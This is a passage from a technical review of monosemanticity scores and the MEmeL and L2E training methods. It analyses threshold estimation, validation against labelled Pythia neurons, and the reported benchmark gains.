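If the g tokens in a passage were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/g. A correlation of ρ between them reduces the accuracy of the mean as much as dividing the number of tokens by 1 + (g − 1)ρ. With ρ = 0.1 and g = 2,048, this divisor is about 206, so a batch of 32,768 tokens estimates the mean about as accurately as 159 independent tokens would. If the neuron's activation depended only on the language of the passage, ρ would be 1 and the batch would be equivalent to 16 independent tokens, one per passage.

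The problem is worst for rare features. If 1 percent of passages are French, a batch of 16 has an 85 percent chance of containing none, whereas the same number of tokens drawn independently would include about 328 French ones. After a batch with no French, a French detector's running variance reflects only its background noise, although the count makes the estimate look reliable. The first French passage then produces as many as 2,048 very high scores, because the program scores all its tokens before updating the variance.

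The variance estimate is also too low at the start. An estimate from a single passage averages only (1 − ρ)σ², because it misses the differences between passages. This bias shrinks quickly as the number of passages grows. If all batches contain passages of similar length and variety, the correlation doesn't affect how old and new batches should be weighted against each other, because it makes each batch less informative by the same proportion. But a programmer deciding how long to wait before trusting the scores should count passages as well as tokens.

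Keeping separate statistics for every position in the passage, as the 2025 neuron count suggests, would avoid mixing tokens from the same passage. Each mean and variance would then receive only 16 values per batch, one from each passage. Pooling the positions uses the data better, since with ρ = 0.1 the pooled values are equivalent to about 159 independent ones, but with separate statistics the count would be closer to the real sample size.

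## Setting a cut-off for high scores

A training method that suppresses high-scoring activations needs a rule for which scores count as high. The Monosemantic Scale has no natural dividing line, and Wang and colleagues thought a universal threshold impractical, so their methods select scores by rank. MEmeL selects a fixed number of the highest scores. L2E, which they proposed in 2025 for pretraining (the long first stage of training on general text), aims to select a fixed percentage.

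### Taking the top few

MEmeL ranks the scores in a layer and selects the top k. Wang and colleagues tried k = 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100. Their main text describes selecting the top neuron in each batch, but an appendix describes selecting one for each input. With k = 1 and 64 inputs in a batch, the second method would suppress 64 activations instead of one.

Selecting a fixed number of top scores sets a higher cut-off in larger layers. If all activations are normally distributed noise, the cut-off for the top 100 of 4,096 scores is about 5.1, but for the top 100 of 5,242,880 it is about 18. Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that suppressing a few dozen activations in a layer of that size would have a negligible effect.

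They therefore wanted a much larger k, about 2 percent of the layer, which makes ranking slow. Finding the highest of N scores takes about N comparisons, and repeating the search k times takes about kN. For 2 percent of 5,242,880 scores, k is about 105,000 and kN is about 550 billion. Sorting all the scores takes roughly N log₂ N comparisons, or 117 million. Keeping a running list of the k highest in a suitable data structure takes up to about N log₂ k, or 87 million. Comparing every score with a known threshold takes only N, or 5.2 million.

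Quickselect also finds the exact k-th largest value, without sorting all the others, in average time proportional to N. It still has to go through much of the data several times, so using a known threshold takes less computation.

### A threshold that corrects itself

L2E starts with a warm-up. For the first several batches, it finds the k-th largest score exactly, and it uses the average of these values as its initial threshold, τ. From then on it selects every activation that scores above τ, counts how many there are, and updates the threshold:

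τ ← τ + (k* − k)/N,

where k* is the number selected and k is the target. Since k*/N is the share selected and k/N is 0.02, the threshold moves by the difference between the two shares. If 5 percent of the scores exceed τ, it rises by 0.03, which makes the next selection smaller. If only 1 percent do, it falls by 0.01.

These movements balance out when, on average, 2 percent of scores exceed τ. At that point τ is the 98th percentile of the scores, which the program has estimated without storing or sorting them.

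The share can still vary from batch to batch. Wang and colleagues wanted this because they reasoned that a batch that activates fewer monosemantic neurons should undergo less suppression. Suppose 5 percent of the scores in one batch exceed τ and none in the next batch do. L2E selects 5 percent from the first batch and none from the second, whereas exact ranking would take 2 percent from each.

The cut-off of 2 percent was chosen because it gave the lowest False Killing Rate, the share of suppressed activations whose input does not carry the neuron's best-matching feature.

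### How fast the threshold settles

The threshold τ is corrected faster when more scores lie close to it. If a neuron's activations are normally distributed, 2 percent of them are more than 2.326 standard deviations from the mean, so the correct threshold is 2.326², or 5.41. The density of φ at that point is the height of the normal curve at 2.326 divided by 2.326, which is 0.0267/2.326 = 0.0115. If τ is too high by a small amount e, the selected share is too low by about 0.0115e, and the next update lowers τ by that amount.

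Each batch removes about 1.15 percent of the remaining error. The error halves every 60 batches and falls to 37 percent of its original size after 1/0.0115 ≈ 87 batches, the time constant of the process.

A threshold that is far too low corrects faster than one that is far too high. It can rise by up to 0.98 in one batch, if every score exceeds it, but can never fall by more than 0.02. It would take about 125 batches to rise from 0 to 5, and about 300 to fall from 10 to 6.

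Heavier tails slow the correction further, because they spread the high scores over a wider range and leave fewer near the threshold. The table compares normally distributed activations with activations that follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. It includes the three targets Wang and colleagues tested.

| Target | Correct τ, normal | Time constant, normal | Correct τ, Laplace | Time constant, Laplace |
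|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 178 batches | 10.6 | 461 batches |
| 2% | 5.4 | 87 batches | 7.7 | 196 batches |
| 3% | 4.7 | 57 batches | 6.1 | 117 batches |

The warm-up avoids most of this delay in L2E. Even without it, a few hundred batches with a poor threshold would have affected only a small part of L2E's training runs, which lasted about 14,300 batches. The same delay could distort much of a 1,000-batch run. Even a good warm-up can go out of date, though, because activations change quickly at the start of pretraining.

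The threshold τ keeps fluctuating slightly. Suppose the share of scores above the correct threshold varies between batches with a standard deviation of 0.01, half the target share. The variance of τ is then about 0.01²/(2 × 0.0115) = 0.0044, so its standard deviation is about 0.07.

All this assumes that k*, k and N are counted over the same set of scores. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023) describes training with batches of 1,024 passages, and L2E's experiments keep that batch size. If a program counted k* and k over the whole batch but N over one passage, every update would be 1,024 times too large. Each update would then move τ by 1,024 × 0.0115 = 11.8 times the error, and τ would swing back and forth without settling.

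### Running time and accuracy

Wang and colleagues measured the average time per training step for three Pythia models. The percentages are the increase over ordinary training.

| Model | Ordinary training | MEmeL | L2E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 606 ms | 665 ms (+9.7%) | 627 ms (+3.4%) |
| 410 million | 2,383 ms | 2,727 ms (+14.4%) | 2,432 ms (+2.1%) |
| 2.8 billion | 11,285 ms | 14,331 ms (+27.0%) | 11,452 ms (+1.5%) |

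Ordinary training of the largest model for 14,300 steps would take about 45 hours. MEmeL would add 12 hours, and L2E would add 40 minutes.

Sorting does not fully explain MEmeL's extra time per step, which grows about 52 times, from 59 milliseconds in the smallest model to 3,046 in the largest. The number of scores per layer grows fivefold, so the time to sort a layer should grow about 5.6 times. If MEmeL suppressed neurons in the same number of layers in each model, something else, perhaps memory use, must account for most of the increase. The timings also don't isolate the time spent on the threshold, because L2E suppresses activations differently, by adding a penalty to the training loss instead of replacing the activations.

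L2E's share of the total computation falls as models grow because its comparisons increase in proportion to layer width, while most of the model's own calculations increase with the square of that width.

To see whether the threshold also affects accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained versions of L2E that used exact ranking instead. They tested the three models on ARC-Challenge, PIQA and SciQ, three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics. Each model answered every set once without worked examples and once with five, which gives 18 comparisons. The moving threshold did better in 13, exact ranking in four, and they tied in one.

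Wang and colleagues describe this as a consistent advantage, but three of the 13 wins are doubtful. With five worked examples, the smallest model's scores under exact ranking match, to four decimal places, those reported elsewhere in the same work for dropout, which switches off activations at random. The reported improvement over ordinary training is 4.1 percent, but these scores give only 0.4 percent. A copying error seems likely. Without those three comparisons, the count is ten to four.

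The largest model's results are also mixed. With five worked examples, the threshold raised its accuracy on SciQ from 45.9 to 49.1 percent but lowered its accuracy on PIQA from 69.2 to 68.2 percent. None of these figures has a margin of error. A large effect would be surprising anyway if the ranking covered the whole batch. The 98th percentile should differ little between batches of 1,024 varied passages, so the two methods would then select nearly the same activations. The time saved is a much better reason to use the threshold.

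### What L2E counts as a neuron

The figure of 5,242,880 neurons per layer comes from counting each coordinate separately at every position in the text. The sizes of the two smaller models confirm this. Biderman and colleagues give their widths as 512 and 1,024, and multiplying these by the 2,048 tokens in a passage gives 1,048,576 and 2,097,152, the layer sizes that Wang and colleagues list.

In one place, the paper also labels these figures as parameters per layer, which can't be right. The largest model has about 2.52 billion parameters outside its embeddings (the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back), or about 79 million for each of its 32 layers.

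If a neuron is one coordinate of a layer, "2 percent of neurons" misdescribes what L2E suppresses. In the largest model, each layer that L2E scores has 2,560 coordinates at each of 2,048 positions, or 5,242,880 activations per passage. Two percent of these is about 105,000, which could come from 51 coordinates at every position or from all 2,560 coordinates at about 41 positions each. If the activations were independent noise, the chance of a given coordinate not being selected at any position would be 0.98²⁰⁴⁸, or about one in 10¹⁸. L2E would then suppress every coordinate somewhere in practically every passage.

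L2E also scores a different kind of coordinate from the French-responding neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found. Those neurons are inside the transformer blocks that are stacked to form a language model, while L2E scores the hidden state, which is the output of a whole block, as in the base models of Fereidouni and colleagues. Features have less reason to line up with the hidden state's coordinates, so it is a less promising place to look for monosemantic neurons.

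### A percentage always selects something

With a percentage target, L2E selects the same share regardless of how many monosemantic neurons there are. In a layer of pure noise, L2E would settle at a threshold of 5.4 and suppress the most extreme 2 percent of the noise.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the 2 percent thresholds plotted for the middle two layers of the three Pythia models are close to that value, at roughly 5.0 to 5.6. We would expect this if most coordinates were close to normally distributed, which is plausible because each one adds up contributions from many parts of the network. But a mixture of very sparse coordinates and moderately heavy-tailed ones could have the same 98th percentile, so the match isn't proof. And if rare, strong responses made up 0.1 percent of all activations and the rest were normal noise, the threshold would still be about 5.5, but 95 percent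 of what L2E suppressed would be noise.

A layer with many monosemantic neurons can cause trouble too. Suppose every neuron in a layer is a noise-free detector that is on for 1 percent of inputs. Then 1 percent of the scores are 99 and the rest are 0.01. While τ is between these values, L2E selects exactly the right activations. But they are only half of the 2 percent target, so τ falls by 0.01 per batch until it drops below 0.01. In the next batch L2E selects every activation, and τ jumps by 0.98 and then starts falling again. The share selected averages exactly 2 percent over each 99-batch cycle. Real layers have a smoother spread of scores, which would prevent such jumps, but they can still contain fewer genuine responses than the target requires.

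If training lowers the highest scores, τ falls too, so L2E still selects its target of 2 percent of the activations. The number selected therefore can't show whether suppression has made the layer less monosemantic, although a change in τ might.

A fixed cut-off of 25 would avoid this, because L2E would then select only about three of 5,242,880 normally distributed noise values. But the cut-off would also miss most responses of a genuine detector whose typical response is only five times its background fluctuation.

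## Checking the variance-normalised score against labelled neurons

The 2023 paper justifies φ mainly by arguing how monosemantic neurons ought to behave. Yan and colleagues doubted whether monosemanticity has a ground truth to check such a score against. Wang and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on L2E, cite Yan and colleagues on the missing validation and try to provide it by computing φ for neurons that sparse probing had already matched to a label.

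### Two comparisons

Wang and colleagues took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and picked the ten neurons that sparse probing ranked highest. They used three labelled sets from Gurnee and colleagues, covering natural languages, programming languages, and data subsets (sources of text such as Wikipedia or patents). Each set has nine features.

They first compared each neuron's average φ on inputs with its feature to its average φ on all other inputs. They then compared the same neurons with ten random ones, using the feature on which each neuron had its highest average. The second comparison is needed because every neuron averages at least 1 on some feature, since φ averages 1 over all inputs and the nine group averages can't all be below that. For a neuron that outputs normally distributed noise, with about 600 inputs per group, the highest of the nine averages would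 be about 1.1 by chance.

The probed neurons scored higher on their feature than off it, and higher than the random neurons, except in the 70-million-parameter model on programming languages. Probing worked poorly there, so this exception is weak evidence against φ. If the ten probed neurons were poor detectors, they should have scored low on a good measure.

### How good the labels are

The three sets differ a lot in quality. The natural-language set has 28,084 reliably labelled passages from European Parliament proceedings. Gurnee and colleagues worry that the passages are all similar in style and topic, so a probe might find a neuron for something other than the language. The similarity also helps, because a neuron for agriculture or budgets should not separate French from German very well. But in this set, a neuron that responds only to formal French would look the same as one that responds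 to all French.

The programming-language set has 5,397 files from GitHub, labelled by a program that predicts each file's language. The researchers kept files whose labels had more than 90 percent confidence. They skipped the first 50 tokens of each file to avoid licence notices, but the rest of the file can still contain comments, and many code neurons don't fire on them. Probes were least accurate on HTML and XML files, which can consist largely of ordinary prose.

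Each of the 8,413 passages in the third set is labelled only by its source. GitHub and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers, are separate labels, although both contain code. A neuron that responds only to code would therefore appear to respond to two features.

Gurnee and colleagues also averaged each neuron's activations over the whole passage of up to 512 tokens. Averaging removes much of the background noise. Suppose a neuron's activation is one standard deviation higher on French tokens than on others, and its fluctuations at any two tokens of a passage have a correlation of 0.1. Averaging over 512 tokens reduces the variance of the fluctuations to (1 + 511 × 0.1)/512 = 0.10 times its original value, so the gap between French and other passages grows to 3.1 standard deviations. If Wang and colleagues used the same averages, φ would look better in their test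 than in training, where it scores individual tokens.

A more basic problem is that nobody has shown that the reference neurons are monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues think their language neurons are monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove, because a neuron may also respond to features so rare that random samples miss them. In 2023 they knew of no neuron in a transformer language model that had been rigorously shown to be monosemantic.

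### Why the check is partly circular

Sparse probing and φ both score a neuron higher when its average activation on one group of inputs differs from its average on the rest. To see how much they overlap, let D be the difference between a neuron's average activation on inputs with its feature and its average on inputs with the other eight features. Let σ₁² be the variance of its activation among inputs with the feature, σ₀² the variance among the rest, and S² the variance over the whole set.

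With nine equal groups, the overall mean lies D/9 from the average of the rest and 8D/9 from the average on the feature. The average squared distance from the overall mean is therefore 64D²/81 + σ₁² with the feature and D²/81 + σ₀² without it. Dividing by S² gives

average φ with the feature = (64D²/81 + σ₁²) / S²

average φ without the feature = (D²/81 + σ₀²) / S².

Gurnee and colleagues use the size of D, the mean difference, to shortlist 1,024 neurons per layer before training any probes. That is half of each layer in the smallest Pythia model and a sixteenth in the largest they studied. The probes then favour neurons whose D is large compared with their spread. If the spread is the same with and without the feature, the first formula gives a higher value than the second for any nonzero D, so every neuron with any difference would pass the first comparison.

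The table shows the average scores in that case. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the best single threshold would classify correctly if the activations were normally distributed and half of the inputs had the feature.

| D, in standard deviations | Accuracy | Average φ with the feature | Average φ without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.6 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 99% | 6.0 | 0.38 |
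| No noise | 100% | 8.0 | 0.125 |

When the spreads are equal, ranking neurons by their average φ on a feature is the same as ranking them by the F-statistic, a standard measure that compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Gurnee and colleagues had already tried using the F-statistic to choose neurons for their probes. For single neurons, it gave an average F1 of 0.832, the same as the mean difference. We should therefore expect neurons chosen by one method to do well on the other.

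A neuron can fail the first comparison if its activations vary enough on the other eight features. It fails when σ₀² > σ₁² + 7D²/9. For example, a neuron that outputs 1 on French, 3 on German and 0 on the other languages scores 0.34 on French and an average of 1.08 on the other eight features. The positive results therefore suggest that the probed neurons do not respond much more strongly to another feature on the list.

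But a neuron that responds equally to French and German easily passes the test. It scores 3.5 on French and averages (3.5 + 7 × 2/7)/8 = 0.69 on the other languages. This neuron is polysemantic if French and German count as separate features, and a test of a monosemanticity score should detect this.

The second comparison has a similar weakness. The probed neurons are the best ten out of at least 12,288, and they were chosen with the same labels that Wang and colleagues then used for scoring. The random neurons were not selected this way. The class selectivity index would probably pass this comparison too.

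Luck in selecting the neurons is a much smaller concern. If all 12,288 neurons produced only noise, the best of them would have a D of about 0.17 standard deviations on the programming languages, which gives an average φ of just 1.02. High scores would therefore show that the probed neurons respond differently to their feature, but not that φ can find such neurons without labels.

Equal groups also keep the scores low. The average over all nine groups is 1, so no group can average more than 9. A neuron would reach 9 only if its activation equalled its mean on every other input and moved equally far above and below that mean on inputs with the feature. Its D would then be zero, so a shortlist based on the mean difference would miss it. A perfect detector scores only 8 in this test, compared with 99 for a feature found in 1 percent of inputs. The test therefore doesn't cover the high scores,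 where φ is supposed to be most useful.

### The False Killing Rate

Wang and colleagues also used the False Killing Rate to check whether suppression would target the right activations. If L2E suppresses a French neuron 100 times and 20 of those inputs are not French, the rate is 20 percent. The rate equals 1 minus the precision used in probing, where φ above a cut-off counts as a prediction that the input has the feature. Choosing activations at random would give a rate of 8/9, or 89 percent, because only one input in nine has any given feature.

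For the 70-million-parameter model with 1 percent of activations suppressed, the rates were as follows.

| Labelled set | False Killing Rate |
|---|---|
| Natural languages | 5.2% |
| Data subsets | 21.8% |
| Programming languages | 67% |

The result for natural languages is very good, but for programming languages two in three suppressions were wrong. Some of those errors may come from the labels. If a neuron responds to JavaScript, suppressing it on a web page with a long script counts as an error because the file is labelled HTML. A neuron that responds to a construct equally common in C, C++ and Java would have an error rate of 2/3. Whatever the cause, the error rate varies too much between the sets for the natural-language figure to represent features in general.

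The rate also does not count the responses that L2E fails to suppress. If a French neuron is active on 1,000 French passages and L2E suppresses it on three of them and nowhere else, the rate is zero.

The rates were lowest with a cut-off of about 2 percent, L2E's target. The ceiling on φ may explain why a stricter cut-off didn't give a cleaner selection. If most other activations in these sets followed a Laplace distribution, a perfect detector's score of 8 would exceed the 2 percent cut-off of about 7.7 but not the 1 percent cut-off of about 10.6. The 1 percent cut-off would then select only outliers from other neurons.

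If that explanation is right, the best percentage depends on having nine equally common features. A detector for a feature in 1 percent of the training text scores 99 and passes both cut-offs, so the reason for preferring 2 percent would no longer apply. Wang and colleagues would need to measure the rate on text with realistic feature frequencies before applying the 2 percent target to pretraining.

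### What an independent test would need

No later study appears to have tested φ independently. Such a test would have to choose neurons without using the labels it will later use to check the score. A researcher could rank all the neurons in a layer by an upper quantile of φ on unlabelled text, take some from the top, middle and bottom, and only then find out what each responds to. The sample should include neurons known to respond to two or more features, because the score is meant to separate them from monosemantic neurons.

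Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separate selection from scoring in this way, though for a different measure. They looked for neurons that respond to a word such as "bank" whatever its meaning. They first picked neurons that fired reliably for the word and more strongly than for other words, without using information about meaning. They then checked whether these neurons distinguished the financial sense from the riverside one. In GPT-2, 67.3 percent of the neurons barely distinguished the senses, and 0.1 percent distinguished them strongly.

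They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Doing this to neurons selective for the second sense of a word raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the first. For neurons selective for the first sense, the changes were 0.55 on sentences with that sense and −0.10 on sentences with the second. Random neurons gave changes of −0.64 and −0.32, so only the 2.62 increase is clearly larger in size than the changes from random neurons. A test of φ would also need a random-neuron control.

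Another way to avoid circularity is to choose neurons by their weights and score them by their activations. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial data with 25 clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the directions that matter for one cluster. They measured the share of each specialised neuron's squared activation that came from its cluster, which would be 0.04 for a neuron that fired equally on all 25.

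The average share was between 0.44 and 0.95, depending on the activation function. With GELU, the function in the Pythia models, only 46 percent of the specialised neurons had a share above one half. This test is more convincing than the L2E test because many neurons could fail it, and did. The measure is also close to φ. With nine equal features, dividing a neuron's average φ on one feature by nine gives that feature's share of the neuron's total squared distance from its mean. For a perfect on-off neuron, this share is 8/9.

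A score can also be tested on simulated neurons with known right answers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) does this for measures of how well a concept describes a neuron, using ideal neurons with many different activation frequencies. One test doubles the number of inputs labelled with the concept by adding random ones, which should lower the score a good measure gives. The opposite test removes correct labels at random.

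The average φ on a feature would pass only the first of these tests. For a perfect French detector, doubling the number of inputs labelled French would lower the average from 8 to (8 + 1/8)/2 = 4.06. But if we removed half of the French labels, the inputs still labelled French would average 8. Only the average on the other inputs would change, rising from 0.125 to 0.59.

Without a list of features, a judge can examine a neuron's strongest inputs and try to work out what it responds to. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the judge and checks it on a prediction task, in five runs with 100 randomly chosen neurons each. The number of images per neuron ranged from 2 to 50, and the judge labelled fewer neurons monosemantic when it was given more images. A comparison with φ would therefore have to give the judge the same number of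 inputs for every neuron, preferably including some that activate the neuron only moderately.

The test would also have to cover the running estimate. The L2E validation used a fully trained model and took the mean and variance from a fixed, balanced set of inputs, not from the running values that Wang and colleagues use during training. A researcher could save these running values at several points in training, freeze the model at each one, and score the same labelled passages twice, once with the running values and once with a mean and variance computed from a large sample of the training text. Any difference between the two scores would come from the estimator. Comparing the second set of scores with the labels would test φ itself.

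## What the scores say about model size and performance

Wang and colleagues proposed φ because they believe that networks contain fewer monosemantic neurons as they grow, and that this is a key reason larger networks perform better. They therefore expect suppressing such neurons during training to improve performance. Yan and colleagues, however, found no consistent relationship between monosemanticity and model size, and they recommend encouraging monosemanticity.

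### Are larger models less monosemantic?

Wang and colleagues compare a small network to a pupil who memorises answers and a large one to an adult who can work them out. In this comparison, monosemantic neurons are the memorised answers. Their first evidence came from deactivating a French neuron in each of three Pythia models. Prediction error on French text rose most in the 70-million-parameter model and least in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

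This shows that the neuron matters less in the larger model, not that it is less monosemantic. In all three models, error rose sharply only on French text, so by this test the neuron was monosemantic at every size. The largest model has about 524,000 neurons and the smallest about 12,000, so the largest is more likely to have other French neurons that can make up for the missing one.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared six Pythia models more directly. They took 1,000 random neurons from each model and found the labelled feature on which each neuron had its highest average φ. They then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the φ values on those features with the values on all inputs. This statistic is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the shares of the two groups that fall below the cut-off. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't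 overlap. The statistic fell as the models grew, although the smallest model gave abnormal results on programming languages.

Suppose a share q of the neurons are noise-free detectors, each for one of the nine features, and the rest output noise. A detector scores 8 on its feature and 0.125 on everything else. If the cut-off is between these values, 8/9 of the detectors' scores on all inputs fall below it, but none of their scores on their best features do. The noise neurons contribute about equally to both groups, so the statistic is about 8q/9. If each detector responded equally to two features instead, the statistic would be about 7q/9.

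Giving every detector a second feature lowers the statistic by only an eighth, while halving the number of detectors halves it. The downward trend may mean only that a smaller share of neurons responds to the nine listed features. That share could fall even if larger models had more French neurons, as long as the rest of the network grew faster. It could also fall if larger models had neurons for narrower features that the labels don't cover, such as particular Python constructs.

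Wang and colleagues also found that the False Killing Rate rises with model size, which they take as further support. But they always selected 2 percent of activations. If a smaller share of neurons responds to a listed feature, more of that 2 percent will be errors, even if the remaining detectors have not become polysemantic.

### Why simple suppression backfires

MEmeL is meant to make the layers after a monosemantic neuron stop relying on it and the layers before it stop activating it so strongly. Replacing a high activation with the neuron's past mean achieves the first aim, because the later layers then have to get the information from other neurons, but the second aim is harder to achieve.

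After each batch, training adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. Suppose a neuron has a mean output of 1 but outputs 7 on pictures of cats. MEmeL passes 1 to the next layer instead of 7. If the 7 was useful, a number larger than 1 would reduce the error, so training adjusts the weights to raise the 1, say to 2. The effect on the neuron depends on how the program produced the 1.

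| How the program produces the 1 | Value passed on | Change in the neuron's own activation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the activation with a constant | 1 | None |
| Subtracts a constant 6 | z − 6 | From 7 to 8 |
| Reverse Deactivation | 8 − z | From 7 to 6 |

With the first method, the weights that produce the activation receive no signal from this neuron. With the second, training strengthens the response it was supposed to suppress. Reverse Deactivation changes the sign of z, so the same pressure lowers the activation.

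Wang and colleagues prove that this works if the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) is small enough and the error grows as the value passed on moves away from the original activation. The second condition in effect assumes that the neuron's response was useful. If the response was a mistake, and passing on 0 instead of 1 would reduce the error, Reverse Deactivation would raise the neuron's activation from 7 to 8.

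Wang and colleagues tested the three methods on a Swin-Transformer image classifier by updating the model once and then running the same inputs through it again. On average, φ fell by 0.013 percent with Reverse Deactivation and by 0.003 percent with no intervention. It rose by 0.017 percent with the constant and by 0.044 percent with subtraction. These directions fit the theory, but the changes are tiny. A fall of 0.013 percent would lower a score of 99 to 98.99. They attribute this to the small learning rate, a reasonable explanation for a single update, but the experiment doesn't show how monosemantic the model was at the end of training.

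### What MEmeL achieved

Most of the experiments applied MEmeL while fine-tuning a pretrained model. The three tasks were language understanding, using BERT on the GLUE collection of tests; image classification, using three sizes of Swin-Transformer on ImageNet; and rainfall forecasting from radar images. The tuned version of MEmeL uses the best of 25 combinations of how many neurons to suppress and how strongly.

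| Task | Original | Subtraction | MEmeL | MEmeL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average score | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy, smallest model | 80.9% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| ImageNet accuracy, middle model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy, largest model | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| Rainfall, squared error (lower is better) | 309.96 | 310.13 | 309.94 | 298.16 |

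Without tuning, only the GLUE gain is noticeable, and it is uneven. Two of the nine scores in the average account for 78 percent of the gain. One is for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the other is for judging whether one sentence implies another. The scores for the original BERT come from the paper that introduced it, not from a new run, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between training runs.

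Subtraction is supposed to make neurons more monosemantic, yet on ImageNet it did almost as well as MEmeL. If the gains came from reducing monosemanticity, the two methods should have had opposite effects. Both methods stop later layers from relying on the suppressed neuron, which may be why they helped.

Wang and colleagues tested the tuned results for statistical significance and report p-values of 0.02 for GLUE, 0.07 for ImageNet and 0.06 for rainfall. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method had no effect. Only the GLUE result is below 0.05, the threshold most researchers use. The ImageNet test seems to compare only three pairs of numbers, one for each model size, since gains of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 points reproduce the reported result exactly.

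The researchers expected MEmeL to help more in pretraining, when a model acquires its general abilities. On the rainfall task, using MEmeL only in pretraining reduced the squared error by 1.29 percent, while using it only in fine-tuning reduced the error by 0.01 percent. But tuned MEmeL reduced the error by 3.8 percent when used only in fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence about which stage matters more.

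### L2E and its penalty

When Wang and colleagues used Reverse Deactivation to pretrain Pythia language models, it lowered the average score on three sets of test questions by 16 percent in the 70-million-parameter model, 7.3 percent in the 410-million one and 3.6 percent in the 2.8-billion one. The researchers think this happened because many responses early in pretraining are not yet useful, which breaks the method's main assumption.

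L2E instead adds a penalty to the training loss for every activation it selects. Wang and colleagues use log φ as the penalty rather than φ, because the variance in φ's denominator can be so small that training becomes unstable. They treat the variance as a constant and drop it, which leaves log (z − z̄)².

Penalising φ pushes an activation towards its neuron's mean with strength 2√φ/S, where S is the neuron's standard deviation. Penalising log φ instead divides that strength by φ, giving 2/(S√φ). An activation with a φ of 100 then gets a push of 0.2/S, while one with a φ of 6.25 gets 0.8/S. Within a neuron, L2E therefore pushes hardest on activations just above the cut-off, which are the ones most likely to be noise.

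The penalty lowered the cut-off for the top 2 percent of φ values in the layers where L2E applied it, especially in the larger models. Wang and colleagues trained each model with and without L2E for 10 percent of the normal number of steps to see whether L2E improved performance. The table gives accuracy without worked examples.

| Test | 70M, ordinary → L2E | 410M | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 17.1 → 18.8% | 18.5 → 20.3% | 22.5 → 23.0% |
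| PIQA | 58.9 → 59.6% | 63.8 → 64.0% | 67.7 → 68.0% |
| SciQ | 64.3 → 65.1% | 74.0 → 74.7% | 79.1 → 81.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 38.8 → 38.1% | 45.5 → 44.2% | 52.2 → 50.4% |

L2E improved every score in the main results table, which covers the first three tests. The ARC-Easy results are in an appendix, and there L2E lowered accuracy in five of six comparisons, counting those with worked examples.

The ARC-Challenge gains are hard to interpret because every score is below 25 percent, roughly the score expected from guessing among four options. The set contains only questions that two simple programs both answered incorrectly, one by retrieving relevant text and the other by using how often words occur together. A weak language model that relies on similar associations could easily do worse than chance. Anything that weakened those associations would then raise its score towards 25 percent, but would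 probably lower its score on ARC-Easy.

The results for Reverse Deactivation support this explanation. It damaged the smallest model, cutting its SciQ accuracy from 64.3 to 44.6 percent, but the model's ARC-Challenge score rose from 17.1 to 18.9 percent, a slightly larger gain than with L2E. A higher score on ARC-Challenge is therefore poor evidence of a better model. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that L2E helps with difficult questions and memorisation with easy ones, but they don't test this against the simpler explanation.

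Wang and colleagues also tried MMLU, a broad set of four-option exam questions. Scores with and without L2E were all between 23.0 and 25.3 percent, again close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. They say they would not conclusively credit their method with the improvements on MMLU and a second broad benchmark without further investigation.

The SciQ result for the largest model is better evidence because the accuracy is far above chance. But dropout raised the same score to 81.3 percent, almost as much as L2E did. Applying L2E to the first and last layers also raised the average score at every size, although Wang and colleagues consider the middle layers more suitable. Both results suggest that L2E may work partly as a general way to keep the model from relying too much on particular activations. Penalising the same number of randomly chosen activations would help show how much φ contributes.

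L2E's name, "Learning Towards Emergence", refers to abilities that appear suddenly once models are large enough. These experiments were too small to test for that. The largest run used about 30 billion tokens, or about 5 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Wang and colleagues estimate that emergence mostly occurs at around 10²² operations, about 20 times as many.

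### Training against class selectivity

Earlier work on image classifiers offers some independent support for suppression. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered class selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds more strongly to one class than to others. Lowering selectivity raised the accuracy of one network, ResNet18, by more than 2 percent on a collection of small photographs. In ResNet20, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and almost eliminating it reduced accuracy by about 2 percent. Raising selectivity significantly reduced accuracy in every model and dataset they tried.

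This experiment is cleaner than MEmeL because it changes the score in both directions. But a neuron with low class selectivity can still be monosemantic. One that responds only to wheels will be active on cars, buses and bicycles, so its class selectivity will be low if these are separate classes. Leavitt and Morcos may therefore have shown only that neurons shouldn't specialise in individual classes.

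### A measure based on weights

Yan and colleagues questioned the trend with model size using the weight-based proxy from Gurnee and colleagues. For each neuron, it multiplies the length of the list of input weights by the constant, or bias, that the neuron adds. A more negative product suggests more superposition. For n features spaced evenly around a circle, Yan and colleagues give the product as

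cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1).

This is 0 for four features, −0.45 for the five in the pentagon, −1 for six and −2.4 for eight. (If the features have length 1, the formula gives the bias alone. Multiplying by the length of the weights, which is 1.45 for the pentagon, changes the values but not their order.)

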